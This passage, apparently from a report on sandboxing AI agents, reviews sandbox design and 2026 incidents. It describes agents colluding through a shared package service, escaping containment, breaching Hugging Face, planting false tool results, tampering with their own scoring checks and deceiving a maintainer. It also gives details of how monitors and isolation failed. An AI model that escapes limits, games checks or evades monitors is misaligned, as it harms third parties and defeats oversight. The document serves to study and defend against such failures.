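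The security software that companies use to monitor employees' computers could detect that the virtual machine was running, but not what happened inside it. Anthropic now lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but concedes that this isn't the same as live monitoring. An agent could damage every file in the selected folder without leaving the sandbox, and the isolation would make it harder for the company to notice the damage in time.

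The failure of Cowork's allowlist filter fits a pattern that Anthropic found across the three products. The mature components (the hypervisors, seccomp and gVisor) held, while parts Anthropic had built itself failed. It recommends using established isolation software and being suspicious of custom additions.

This is one company's judgement of its own products, and the mature parts arguably have the easier job. A hypervisor can isolate a program from the host without information about what the user wants, whereas a network filter has to distinguish legitimate uploads from theft. Mature software also has flaws. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi et al., 2026) cites earlier research on weaknesses in gVisor's network code, and cases in which agents escaped containers and virtual machines through bugs and configuration mistakes. Willison (2026) praised Anthropic's account but complains that vendors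 rarely document their sandboxes well enough for outsiders to know how far to trust them.

### The control loop and the power to grant exceptions

Cowork's first version ran the whole agent inside a virtual machine, including the loop that calls the model and carries out its tool calls. No process outside the virtual machine had the authority to lift its restrictions. Claude Code has such a process, which decides for each command whether to apply the sandbox. Anthropic acknowledges that a persuasive injected instruction or a careless click can lead this process to run a command without the sandbox.

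The exception exists because some legitimate tools don't work inside the sandbox. When a command fails there, Claude can ask to run it again outside. Depending on the settings, the user decides, a second model decides, or the command runs without review. A standing rule that approves the command also approves the unsandboxed retry. Users can turn these retries off, and administrators can do so for a whole organisation. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code runs commands without it unless somebody has changed that default.

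The sandbox also covers only shell commands. Claude's built-in file and web tools follow permission rules instead, and some helper programs run with the user's full access. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* recommends running the whole Claude Code process inside a container, a virtual machine or a standalone version of the sandbox, so that one boundary covers everything.

Anthropic moved Cowork's control loop out of the virtual machine and onto the host, leaving only code execution inside, because any failure while the machine was starting made the entire assistant unusable. Claude can now respond and help with the problem when the machine fails. Anthropic says the effect on security was minimal, because the virtual machine still controls the files and network available to the code Claude runs.

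That argument covers only the code. Anthropic also moved locally installed tool servers to the host, partly because some need to reach other programs there, and it lets administrators decide which servers to allow. If the payments assistant had the same design and its `transfer` function belonged to one of those servers, the virtual machine would not limit payments, and only a gate on the function could.

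An agent that gains full control of a virtual machine's guest system can switch off the controls inside it. Of the six main isolation mechanisms in Cowork, two operate outside the guest's kernel and would keep working. Anthropic relies mostly on these two and deliberately keeps the other four simple.

Abdollahi and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the supervisor, the program that enforces policies and keeps logs. If the supervisor shares a machine with the agent, an agent that takes over the machine can rewrite the policies and the logs. Their system, Airlock, gives the supervisor its own virtual machine, and the processor's hardware protects each machine from the other and from the host. The agent's machine has two external connections, one for network traffic and one for files. Both lead to the supervisor, so even an agent that controls its own kernel has to send its requests there.

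Airlock comes close to Anderson's reference monitor because it mediates all file access and network traffic and relies on hardware to resist tampering. It still requires the processor, its firmware and the supervisor's software to be sound. It doesn't stop the agent from misusing a service it is allowed to use, or eliminate covert channels. In a prototype, network throughput was 51–70% lower than with both programs on one machine, though Abdollahi and colleagues expect a limited effect on typical agent tasks.

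### People as part of the boundary

When a user can approve exceptions, the boundary depends on how carefully the user reviews each request. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the approval rate in Claude Code had reached 97% by August 2026, up from the 93% Anthropic reported earlier. A high rate doesn't prove that users are careless, since most requests are probably routine.

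Better evidence comes from a controlled study for which Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers, who believed it was a coding study. Once in each session, the text of a permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, which could not run. The testers refused it 143 times (13.6%). *Auto mode*, in which a classifier model reviews actions in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers caught only 6 that the classifier missed, so requiring approval from both would have stopped 943.

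Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose than real users, and Anthropic was evaluating a feature that it wanted to make the default, but neither point easily explains the decline. An 84% cut in prompts would turn 100 requests into 16, which would keep many sessions in the early range, though testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands even then.

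People may do better with fewer, larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see but only 3% of individual permission requests. The comparison is loose, because a user may reject a plan because it is a poor solution rather than because it is dangerous.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most misses, it identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. The classifier receives the user's messages and Claude's tool calls but not Claude's explanations, so Claude can't use those explanations to win approval. Anthropic describes the classifier as a control on single actions, to use alongside isolation.

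An approver of this kind doesn't help much when the user has been deceived, as in the February 2026 exercise where Claude sent out credentials in 24 of 25 runs. Limits on the environment could have blocked the transfer, but they must not depend on the same user's approval. In its ordinary interactive mode, Claude Code's sandbox prompts the user to approve each new network destination, and an employee who has just pasted in the attacker's request might well approve it. A stricter setting blocks every unlisted destination without prompting. The equivalent for the payments assistant is a cap that the user can't raise during a conversation, though this will sometimes block a large but genuine bill.

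### Settings as a way in

A sandbox can also fail because somebody changes its settings or because the software reads them at the wrong moment. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received several reports of vulnerabilities in Claude Code. In three cases, the prompt asking the user to trust a downloaded project worked as designed, but material from the project took effect before the user had agreed. Claude Code now waits for the user's answer before it reads the project's configuration. Anderson's requirement that the check always run therefore applies during startup too.

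Anthropic warns that if a sandboxed session can write to the files that configure Claude Code, it can leave behind settings or programs that run without a sandbox at the next launch. The built-in sandbox therefore blocks changes to most of these files, even in folders where the agent may otherwise write, and a rule granting write access doesn't override the block. A project's own settings can't turn off the file restrictions. Users can, but doing so also removes the protection for the configuration files.

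An agent's memory is harder to protect this way, because a read-only rule that kept out injected instructions would also stop the agent from saving anything there. Anthropic expects injected instructions in saved notes and long-lived workspaces to become a bigger problem as agents keep more information between sessions.

### Agents that edit their own experiments

An agent can interfere with its own limits even without an attacker. *The AI Scientist* (2024) describes a system from the company Sakana AI that runs machine-learning experiments and writes papers about them. The system had very little sandboxing. When an experiment ran over the time limit, the system sometimes tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiment faster. In one run, its code kept starting new copies of itself until a person stepped in. In another, it filled nearly a terabyte of storage.

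The system's job was to edit code until the experiment worked, and the time limit was in code it could edit, so no wish to escape is needed to explain these cases. The freedom to edit code was sometimes useful, as when the system added the output folder its developers had forgotten to create. The paper recommends containers and limits on internet access and storage. It is also easy to put the time limit where the system can't edit it, by having a process outside the sandbox stop the experiment.

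*Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes a coding agent that repeatedly rewrites its own code and tests the new versions in sandboxes, under strict time limits. Over 80 rounds, its success rate on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software repairs, rose from 20% to 50%. The researchers found no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour, but in a side experiment on reducing hallucinations, an agent removed the logging that a check relied on. The logging was part of the code the agent could rewrite, so the check could fail even while the sandbox protected the host computer as intended.

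In *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026) looked for similar changes in public records from five systems. They define *harness tampering* by what an edit does, regardless of the model's intent. In their example, an agent makes many useful changes to its scaffold but also adds two lines that replace the measured accuracy with a perfect score. A language model flagged at least one edit as tampering in 63.1% of the Darwin Gödel Machine's rounds. The figures for the other systems ranged from 18.3% to 84.6%.

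Those percentages are uncertain. In tests with planted edits, the auditing model found 74.9% of the tampering but also flagged 6.3% of the harmless edits. If a round contained ten harmless edits and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be

1 − (1 − 0.063)¹⁰ ≈ 0.48

The planted harmless edits closely resembled tampering, so ordinary edits may cause fewer false alarms. Wang and colleagues also found real examples by hand before building the test, so the problem itself isn't an artefact of the auditor.

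Their finding that later versions inherit flagged changes matters more for containment. In the two longest-running systems, changes flagged in the first ten rounds were still present in the final best agent, 80 to 100 rounds later. That agent carried an average of 3.5 flagged changes in the Darwin Gödel Machine and 5.2 in HyperAgents. A tampered score can help get a bad version selected, and every later version then starts from its code.

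Newer systems put the checks where the agent can't edit them. *Infinity Machine* (2026) has a fixed core that rejects any edit to itself and grades solutions in a separate sandbox. The agent has no access to the scoring code or the hidden test data, so it can't read or change its grade. An unusually large improvement goes to review before it takes effect, which is sensible because a broken measurement is one of the likelier explanations. *Self-Harness* (2026) lets a model edit only declared parts of its scaffold, while the model, the evaluator and the benchmark stay fixed. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) keeps every safeguard in parts the agent can't modify, and recommends that people review the code it produces before using it.

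*Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026), a survey, proposes a further rule for permissions: a modified scaffold must never have broader access than the version it came from. If Pₙ is the set of permissions after n changes, the rule is

Pₙ₊₁ ⊆ Pₙ

So no later version can have a permission the original lacked. This rule is easy to check if permissions are a definite list, but it doesn't cover how an agent uses them. The survey describes research in which a few poisoned training tasks led an agent to write permanent rules that turned off security checks in later work. An agent can do that with the access it already has.

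### When a model writes the scaffold

Models now write scaffolds as well as run inside them, so the term "hand-written structure" is inexact. As early as 2024, the AI coding tool Aider wrote significant portions of the code for The AI Scientist.

None of Anderson's requirements concerns who wrote the check. If a model drafts the gate for the daily cap, the gate can be as reliable as one that a programmer typed, provided somebody has established that it enforces the right rule and that the assistant can't change it. A gate's reliability has always depended on these two properties. Human authorship was at best a rough sign of them, because a programmer who writes a gate has usually thought about what it should forbid, and the gate doesn't normally change while the agent is running. When a model writes the code, the operator has to confirm both properties.

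Code that handles language models is often poorly tested. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* cites audits of open-source agent projects in which automated tests covered fewer than half of the lines and branches in this code. If the same model writes both the gate and its tests, the tests may miss the model's errors. For example, if the model misreads the daily cap as a cap on each payment, the gate can pass its tests even though both are wrong.

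The difficulty grows when the scaffold keeps changing. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) represents a self-improving system as a pair (W, C), where W is the model's fixed parameters and C is the code, prompts and tools that the system can alter. Suppose the agent writes a script that diagnoses unreliable tests. In later rounds, it can use the script to check changes it could not check before, so it can make a wider range of changes while W stays the same. Frozen parameters are therefore not enough to show that a system's behaviour has a fixed limit. An operator who lets the payments assistant add tools to its own scaffold would need to review the scaffold after each addition, even if the model never changes.

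## Recorded cases of agents leaving test environments in 2026

Developers test how well a model can attack computer systems by giving it practice targets in an isolated environment. They usually switch off the public product's safeguards so that the result reflects everything the model can do, so containment depends mostly on the environment. In 2026, agents at several organisations left these environments and reached the systems of real companies. Some got out through a flaw in the boundary's software, and some through a connection that nobody knew was open. Others used a permitted service for a purpose its owner hadn't considered. In one further case, a researcher told a model to break out to see whether it could.

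### OpenAI's package service

OpenAI's agents worked in separate containers without a direct connection to the internet. So that they could install software, OpenAI gave them an internal service, built on a product called Artifactory, that fetched and stored public packages. In a technical report from August 2026, OpenAI describes how this service became the agents' main route to the internet and the place where they exchanged messages.

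Agents first wrote a file to the service on April 20. On May 8, during training, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using online documents that it couldn't open, and it tried and failed to reach them through the service. On May 12, an agent that was missing a data file left a note in the service asking other agents for it. Others found such notes and began to leave their own. OpenAI had given the agents shared credentials that let them write files as well as fetch packages, so they didn't need to exploit anything. Lampson's "A Note on the Confinement Problem" describes the same kind of leak, in which a program leaves a file where somebody else will find it.

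By May 26, agents had used a flaw in the service to reach the internet. At about that time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and found some cases of forbidden internet access. A month later, agents taking a test called ExploitGym gained administrator rights over the service. In each of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, the agent must exploit a particular flaw in a program and bring back a piece of secret data, called a "flag", as proof. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to ExploitGym agents that were using the service to send messages and get into the wider network. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.

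On July 4 the agents' traffic brought the service down. OpenAI then found the intrusion, rebuilt the service, removed the shared credentials and blocked the flaw that had allowed administrator access. Cyber tests resumed on July 7. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response had still not recognised how significant the messages were.

By July 8 agents had found another way to leave messages and were back on the internet. On July 9 one of them took full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to connect to the internet directly, but OpenAI's outbound controls blocked the connection. The agent then exploited another flaw in the package service, which had internet access.

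The agents had inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might hold material about their tasks. They found Hugging Face users' credentials on public web pages. Between July 11 and 13, they used these credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run code on 41 of the workers that process its datasets. They also took production credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from one worker to administrator access on several clusters of machines in less than 13 hours. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions.

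Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, before OpenAI had connected the intrusion with OpenAI's agents. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking about its data. At 12:03 UTC on July 19, an alert drew OpenAI's attention to agents inside its own research systems. At 14:43 agents read 956 stored secrets, and at 17:37 responders began to stop the tests. On July 20 the two companies compared stolen credentials and found that they were probably investigating the same incident.

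Three of the conditions for containment failed here. OpenAI checked the connections that a sandbox made, but the package service could also make connections for an agent, so mediation was incomplete. The boundary wasn't tamper-resistant, because agents with administrator rights over the service could alter part of it. Coverage failed because OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart but only limited which services they could use, which left them able to exchange messages.

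### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

OpenAI attributes the attack to *reward hacking*, in which a model earns reward without doing the task as its designers intended. It says the agents were looking for solutions to steal. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives a different explanation. METR, which evaluates AI models, worked with a researcher from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research on about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the main message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

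Many of these agents had impossible tasks because the flaw they were supposed to exploit gave no way in. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task and could have submitted it. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would check their transcripts and reject a flag obtained without exploiting the flaw. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool this check, although as far as METR could establish, OpenAI's version didn't have one.

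The agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. Some risked failing their own task to run an experiment for the group, and one agent handed out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. OpenAI had given each agent its own sandbox, but this limited the damage much less once an experiment that ruined one agent's run could help hundreds of others.

Agents also planted false tool results in at least 96 of the transcripts, though all the cases METR found were small tests. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs shown to its graders and monitors. The two accounts may be compatible if OpenAI means that no agent edited the log itself, which METR didn't see either. But a planted result can still mislead someone reading the log, even if the log records it accurately.

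METR's investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises and looked almost entirely at July 7 to 13. They couldn't query the main model, an internal one that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never meant to release. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although that model had taken part in the incident. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a summary by Redwood researcher Greenblatt (2026), attributes roughly 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI could redact non-public information, and the investigation didn't cover how well its safeguards worked, so the account of which controls failed comes mostly from OpenAI.

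### Impossible tasks, training and prompts

Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 had not been solved by any model in OpenAI's tests. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Agents with larger reasoning budgets also took part more often. An agent that works for longer has more chances to come across the board, so this doesn't necessarily mean that longer reasoning made agents more inclined to cheat.

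In several of the early cases, the task conflicted with the boundary from the start. The agent with the spreadsheet, for example, needed documents from the internet, but its sandbox blocked internet access. OpenAI says that it didn't intend to set impossible tasks, but that faults in its infrastructure make them hard to avoid across very large training runs.

Training sometimes rewarded agents for getting around such obstacles. In one task, an agent had to make a post showing a particular time on a practice social media site, but the interface had no way to set the time. The agent explored its environment, gained full control of it and changed the time directly, which earned a positive reward. In another task, an agent had to recreate a software library by testing inputs against a hidden copy. It broke into the place where the copy was stored and submitted the original code, which also earned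 a reward.

OpenAI later reviewed the written reasoning from one of the training runs behind the main model. Out-of-bounds probing of the infrastructure rose over the reported part of the run. Unauthorised messages between agents stayed roughly level overall, but more serious ones, such as those sharing data the agents weren't supposed to exchange, rose sharply. This is the pattern to expect if training reinforces whatever gets past an obstacle and earns reward. But OpenAI doesn't report a comparison run without those rewards, so the increases could also have other causes, such as the model becoming more capable during training.

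After the incident, OpenAI built a test to measure how often a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym. It found that using the harness and system prompt of a public product could reduce this tendency more than 100-fold. OpenAI identifies the product as ChatGPT in one place and as Codex, its coding agent, in another, and it calls the Codex result preliminary.

This comparison changes both the harness and the system prompt. The harness is written structure, which can limit what an attempt achieves. The system prompt is an instruction, and the one in Codex encourages the model to stay within bounds, while the research models had lighter, more generic prompts. To separate the two effects, OpenAI would have to test the production harness with the research prompt and the research harness with the production prompt. If most of the drop came from the prompt, it would be evidence about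 the model's obedience rather than about containment.

Even a hundredfold drop might not have been enough at this scale. The same drop in the number of agents on the message board would have reduced it from 1,200 to about 12, but a single agent had founded the main board, and once one agent finds a route and shares it, all the others can use it.

### Anthropic's open connections

Two days after OpenAI disclosed the incident, Anthropic began searching its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents found among 141,006 test runs. Another search revealed a fourth, which Anthropic included in a fuller assessment in September.

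All four cases happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to break into a fictional target and retrieve a flag. According to the prompts, Claude had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misconfiguration in environments built by an outside partner. None of the prompts limited where Claude could look for the flag.

| Model | How it came to attack real systems | What it reached | Response to signs that they were real |
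|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, early version | It was unable to abort its task | Third parties' systems | Anthropic has not yet studied this case in depth |
| Claude Opus 4.7, four runs | A real company had the same name as the fictional target | Credentials and several hundred rows of production data | Recognised that the company was real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | It published a malicious package on PyPI, the public store of Python software | 15 systems that installed the package, then a security company's database | Decided that it was in a simulation after all |
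| Internal research model | It scanned about 9,000 targets after failing to reach its own | One company's application | Stopped |

The only barrier between these models and the internet was a sentence in the prompt. Mediation failed completely because the traffic didn't pass through any check. Anthropic acknowledges that validating the network before the tests, or monitoring the tests live, would have helped expose the problem sooner. PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour, but the two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by July 30 hadn't noticed the intrusions.

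In July Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude had mostly treated the real systems as part of a simulation. In September Anthropic said it had relied too heavily on the model's stated beliefs. Its researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from points in the transcript after editing the evidence. Clearer evidence that the internet was real did little to change the model's actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw the tool results one at a time were much more likely to read them as signs of a real system.

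Anthropic now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning and to recklessness, meaning a willingness to risk harm in order to finish a task. Anthropic had seen milder forms of both before, such as when Claude Mythos Preview recklessly searched for users' credentials.

A model's biased reasoning can also mislead a monitor. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning after a run, and it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, which doesn't receive Claude's explanations, would have blocked two of the three main incidents. According to Anthropic, its new monitors that block actions as they happen reliably catch this behaviour.

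### Internet access by design

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge by seven models in July 2026. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2.

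In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It created several false identities and used them to press a project maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. One agent also left public messages on GitHub, the site that hosts the project, offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge. Later agents found the messages and reused the accounts it had left behind.

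AISI says that this was not a sandbox escape and that no agent tried to break out. The virtual machines protected AISI's own systems, as intended. The boundary failed in its coverage, because it did not limit what an agent could do to outsiders once online. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also distinguishes this case, where the access was deliberate, from Anthropic's own misconfigured tests.

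The unsanctioned actions began on July 25. On July 28 AISI's security team noticed data leaving through a network that hides the origin of traffic, and it stopped every run within an hour. The team's general monitoring could raise an alarm after the event but wasn't designed to block an agent's actions during a test. AISI found no real-world harm, but says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on human vigilance.

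A faulty prompt led some agents to believe they couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond its intended scope. AISI doesn't think this fully explains the behaviour, since other agents acted the same way with the right instructions. AISI had not instructed any of the agents to avoid deceiving people, because it hadn't been clear that models with alignment training needed to be told.

On the day AISI published its findings, a second independent tester reported further cases, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green mentions two more: attacks on websites by Google's Gemini, and an OpenAI agent that reached an outside chatbot in September. OpenAI responded by pausing further training runs of its latest internal model.

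### A model told to escape

In most of these cases, agents crossed a boundary while working on something else. *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (Dinaburg, 2026) instead describes a direct test. Dinaburg, of the security firm Trail of Bits, told GPT 5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model for security work, to escape from the kind of virtual machine he would normally use as a sandbox.

The model escaped three times. First it used recently disclosed flaws in the host computer's kernel. After Dinaburg installed every update, it used public flaws that the updates didn't fix. When he then rebuilt the virtual machine software from the latest source code, the model found several previously unknown flaws. It worked on its own for hours, and Dinaburg's main job was to restart the computer when it froze.

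The boundary's own software failed each time, first because of late updates and later because of flaws that no update could have fixed. In *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, Schneier (2026) agrees that an off-the-shelf virtual machine can't contain such an agent.

This was one person's test of one kind of virtual machine, so it doesn't give a success rate. Dinaburg notes that just running a virtual machine with a display gives an attacker more software to exploit. MicroVMs might be harder to escape. Still, the result weakens the case for Anthropic's advice from May to rely on mature isolation software. That advice was based on products in which such software had worked, while Dinaburg's model was a capable attacker instructed to break it.

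### Whether the agents went "rogue"

The press has often used the word "rogue" for these incidents, as in Scientific American's article on the AISI case, *AI agents went rogue again*. CovertSwarm, a security company, rejects the word in *The OpenAI agent didn’t “go rogue”. The containment failed*.

The evidence is mostly against calling the agents "rogue", if that means pursuing aims of their own. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned exercises, and OpenAI and AISI also explain the behaviour as attempts to complete a task. The agents on OpenAI's message board come closest to an exception, since some of them put the group's cheating ahead of their own scores, but the group's purpose was still to pass the test.

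Models behaved differently under the same conditions, so a failure of containment doesn't fully explain these cases. In AISI's tests, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35. In Anthropic's simulated version of the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic treats the lower figure with caution because the newer models acted only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

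Single incidents are weaker evidence of such differences. Anthropic's internal research model stopped after it identified its target as real, which looked like a sign of progress in July. When researchers reran the model from points in the same transcript, it usually continued.

### Would better isolation have been enough?

Anthropic believes that its four incidents wouldn't have happened if the environments had been cut off from the internet as planned. This is very likely true, because the models got out through an open connection. It is harder to tell whether isolation would have prevented the OpenAI case.

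Some commentators see the incident as a failure of ordinary security work. Willison (2026) quotes the security researcher Thomas Ptacek, who believes that an open model from 2025, with suitable tools, could have carried out this kind of escape. Ptacek thinks the incident is surprising only if one assumes that "OpenAI has sounder sandboxes". *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack* also blames a lack of basic engineering, and recommends keeping the record of an agent's actions where the agent can't write to it. iximiuz Labs' *Thoughts on OpenAI's accidental attack against Hugging Face* argues that flaws in the kernel prevent containers from isolating what runs inside them.

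Parts of OpenAI's account support them. The first message board required only credentials that too many agents shared, not a flaw. On July 19 agents got out of a container through a kernel flaw that was already public, and Green criticises OpenAI for rebuilding the package service without fixing that flaw. However, Ptacek's claim about older models is untested, and agents reached Hugging Face through a previously unknown flaw in the package service, which installing updates promptly wouldn't have fixed.

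OpenAI could have closed that route earlier by removing the service, as it did after the incident. At first, it also blocked all outgoing connections from these environments. But some research needs outside material, so the new design gives certain tests access to a cache of web content. In May, agents had used an earlier version of such access to write to Hugging Face and build a relay there to other sites. OpenAI says high-risk tests will have no direct or indirect route to the internet under the new design. Whether that holds will depend on what the cache accepts from agents as well as what it returns.

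Green describes a problem that stronger sandboxes don't solve. In a passage that Willison quotes, he observes that agents in separate sandboxes left each other instructions in a shared store, and that those instructions changed what the recipients did. Personal assistants similarly share email and documents, so a harmful instruction could spread from one to the next like a computer worm. According to Green, OpenAI researchers have shown that models will pass on such instructions, although nobody has yet seen a worm of this kind outside a test.

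The payments assistant has to read and send email, so its sandbox can't block email. Setting the plan before the assistant reads its mail, or labelling what it reads as untrusted, would do more than the sandbox to stop an instruction from spreading.

OpenAI concludes that nobody should assume any single control is fully robust, and calls for multiple overlapping and independent controls to prevent, detect and limit an attack. As with language-model judges, extra controls help only to the extent that they fail in different cases. If they all make an exception for the same package service, a flaw in that service can defeat them all. On July 9, OpenAI's outbound controls blocked other traffic from the agent that had taken over its virtual machine, but failed to contain it because they allowed traffic to the package service.

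The same weakness can undermine both prevention and detection. The secrets that agents read on July 19 included credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alarm less than three hours earlier. Controls can also obstruct each other. Willison describes an attack on Claude Code's auto mode by the researcher Johann Rehberger, who reports that the attack worked 80% of the time. In a few runs, Claude noticed the malicious program and tried to shut it down, but auto mode blocked the command.

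Detection is also of little use if nobody acts on it. The alert on June 27 came two weeks before agents breached Hugging Face, but the staff on call let the test continue. OpenAI says its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. It now expects responders to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false.
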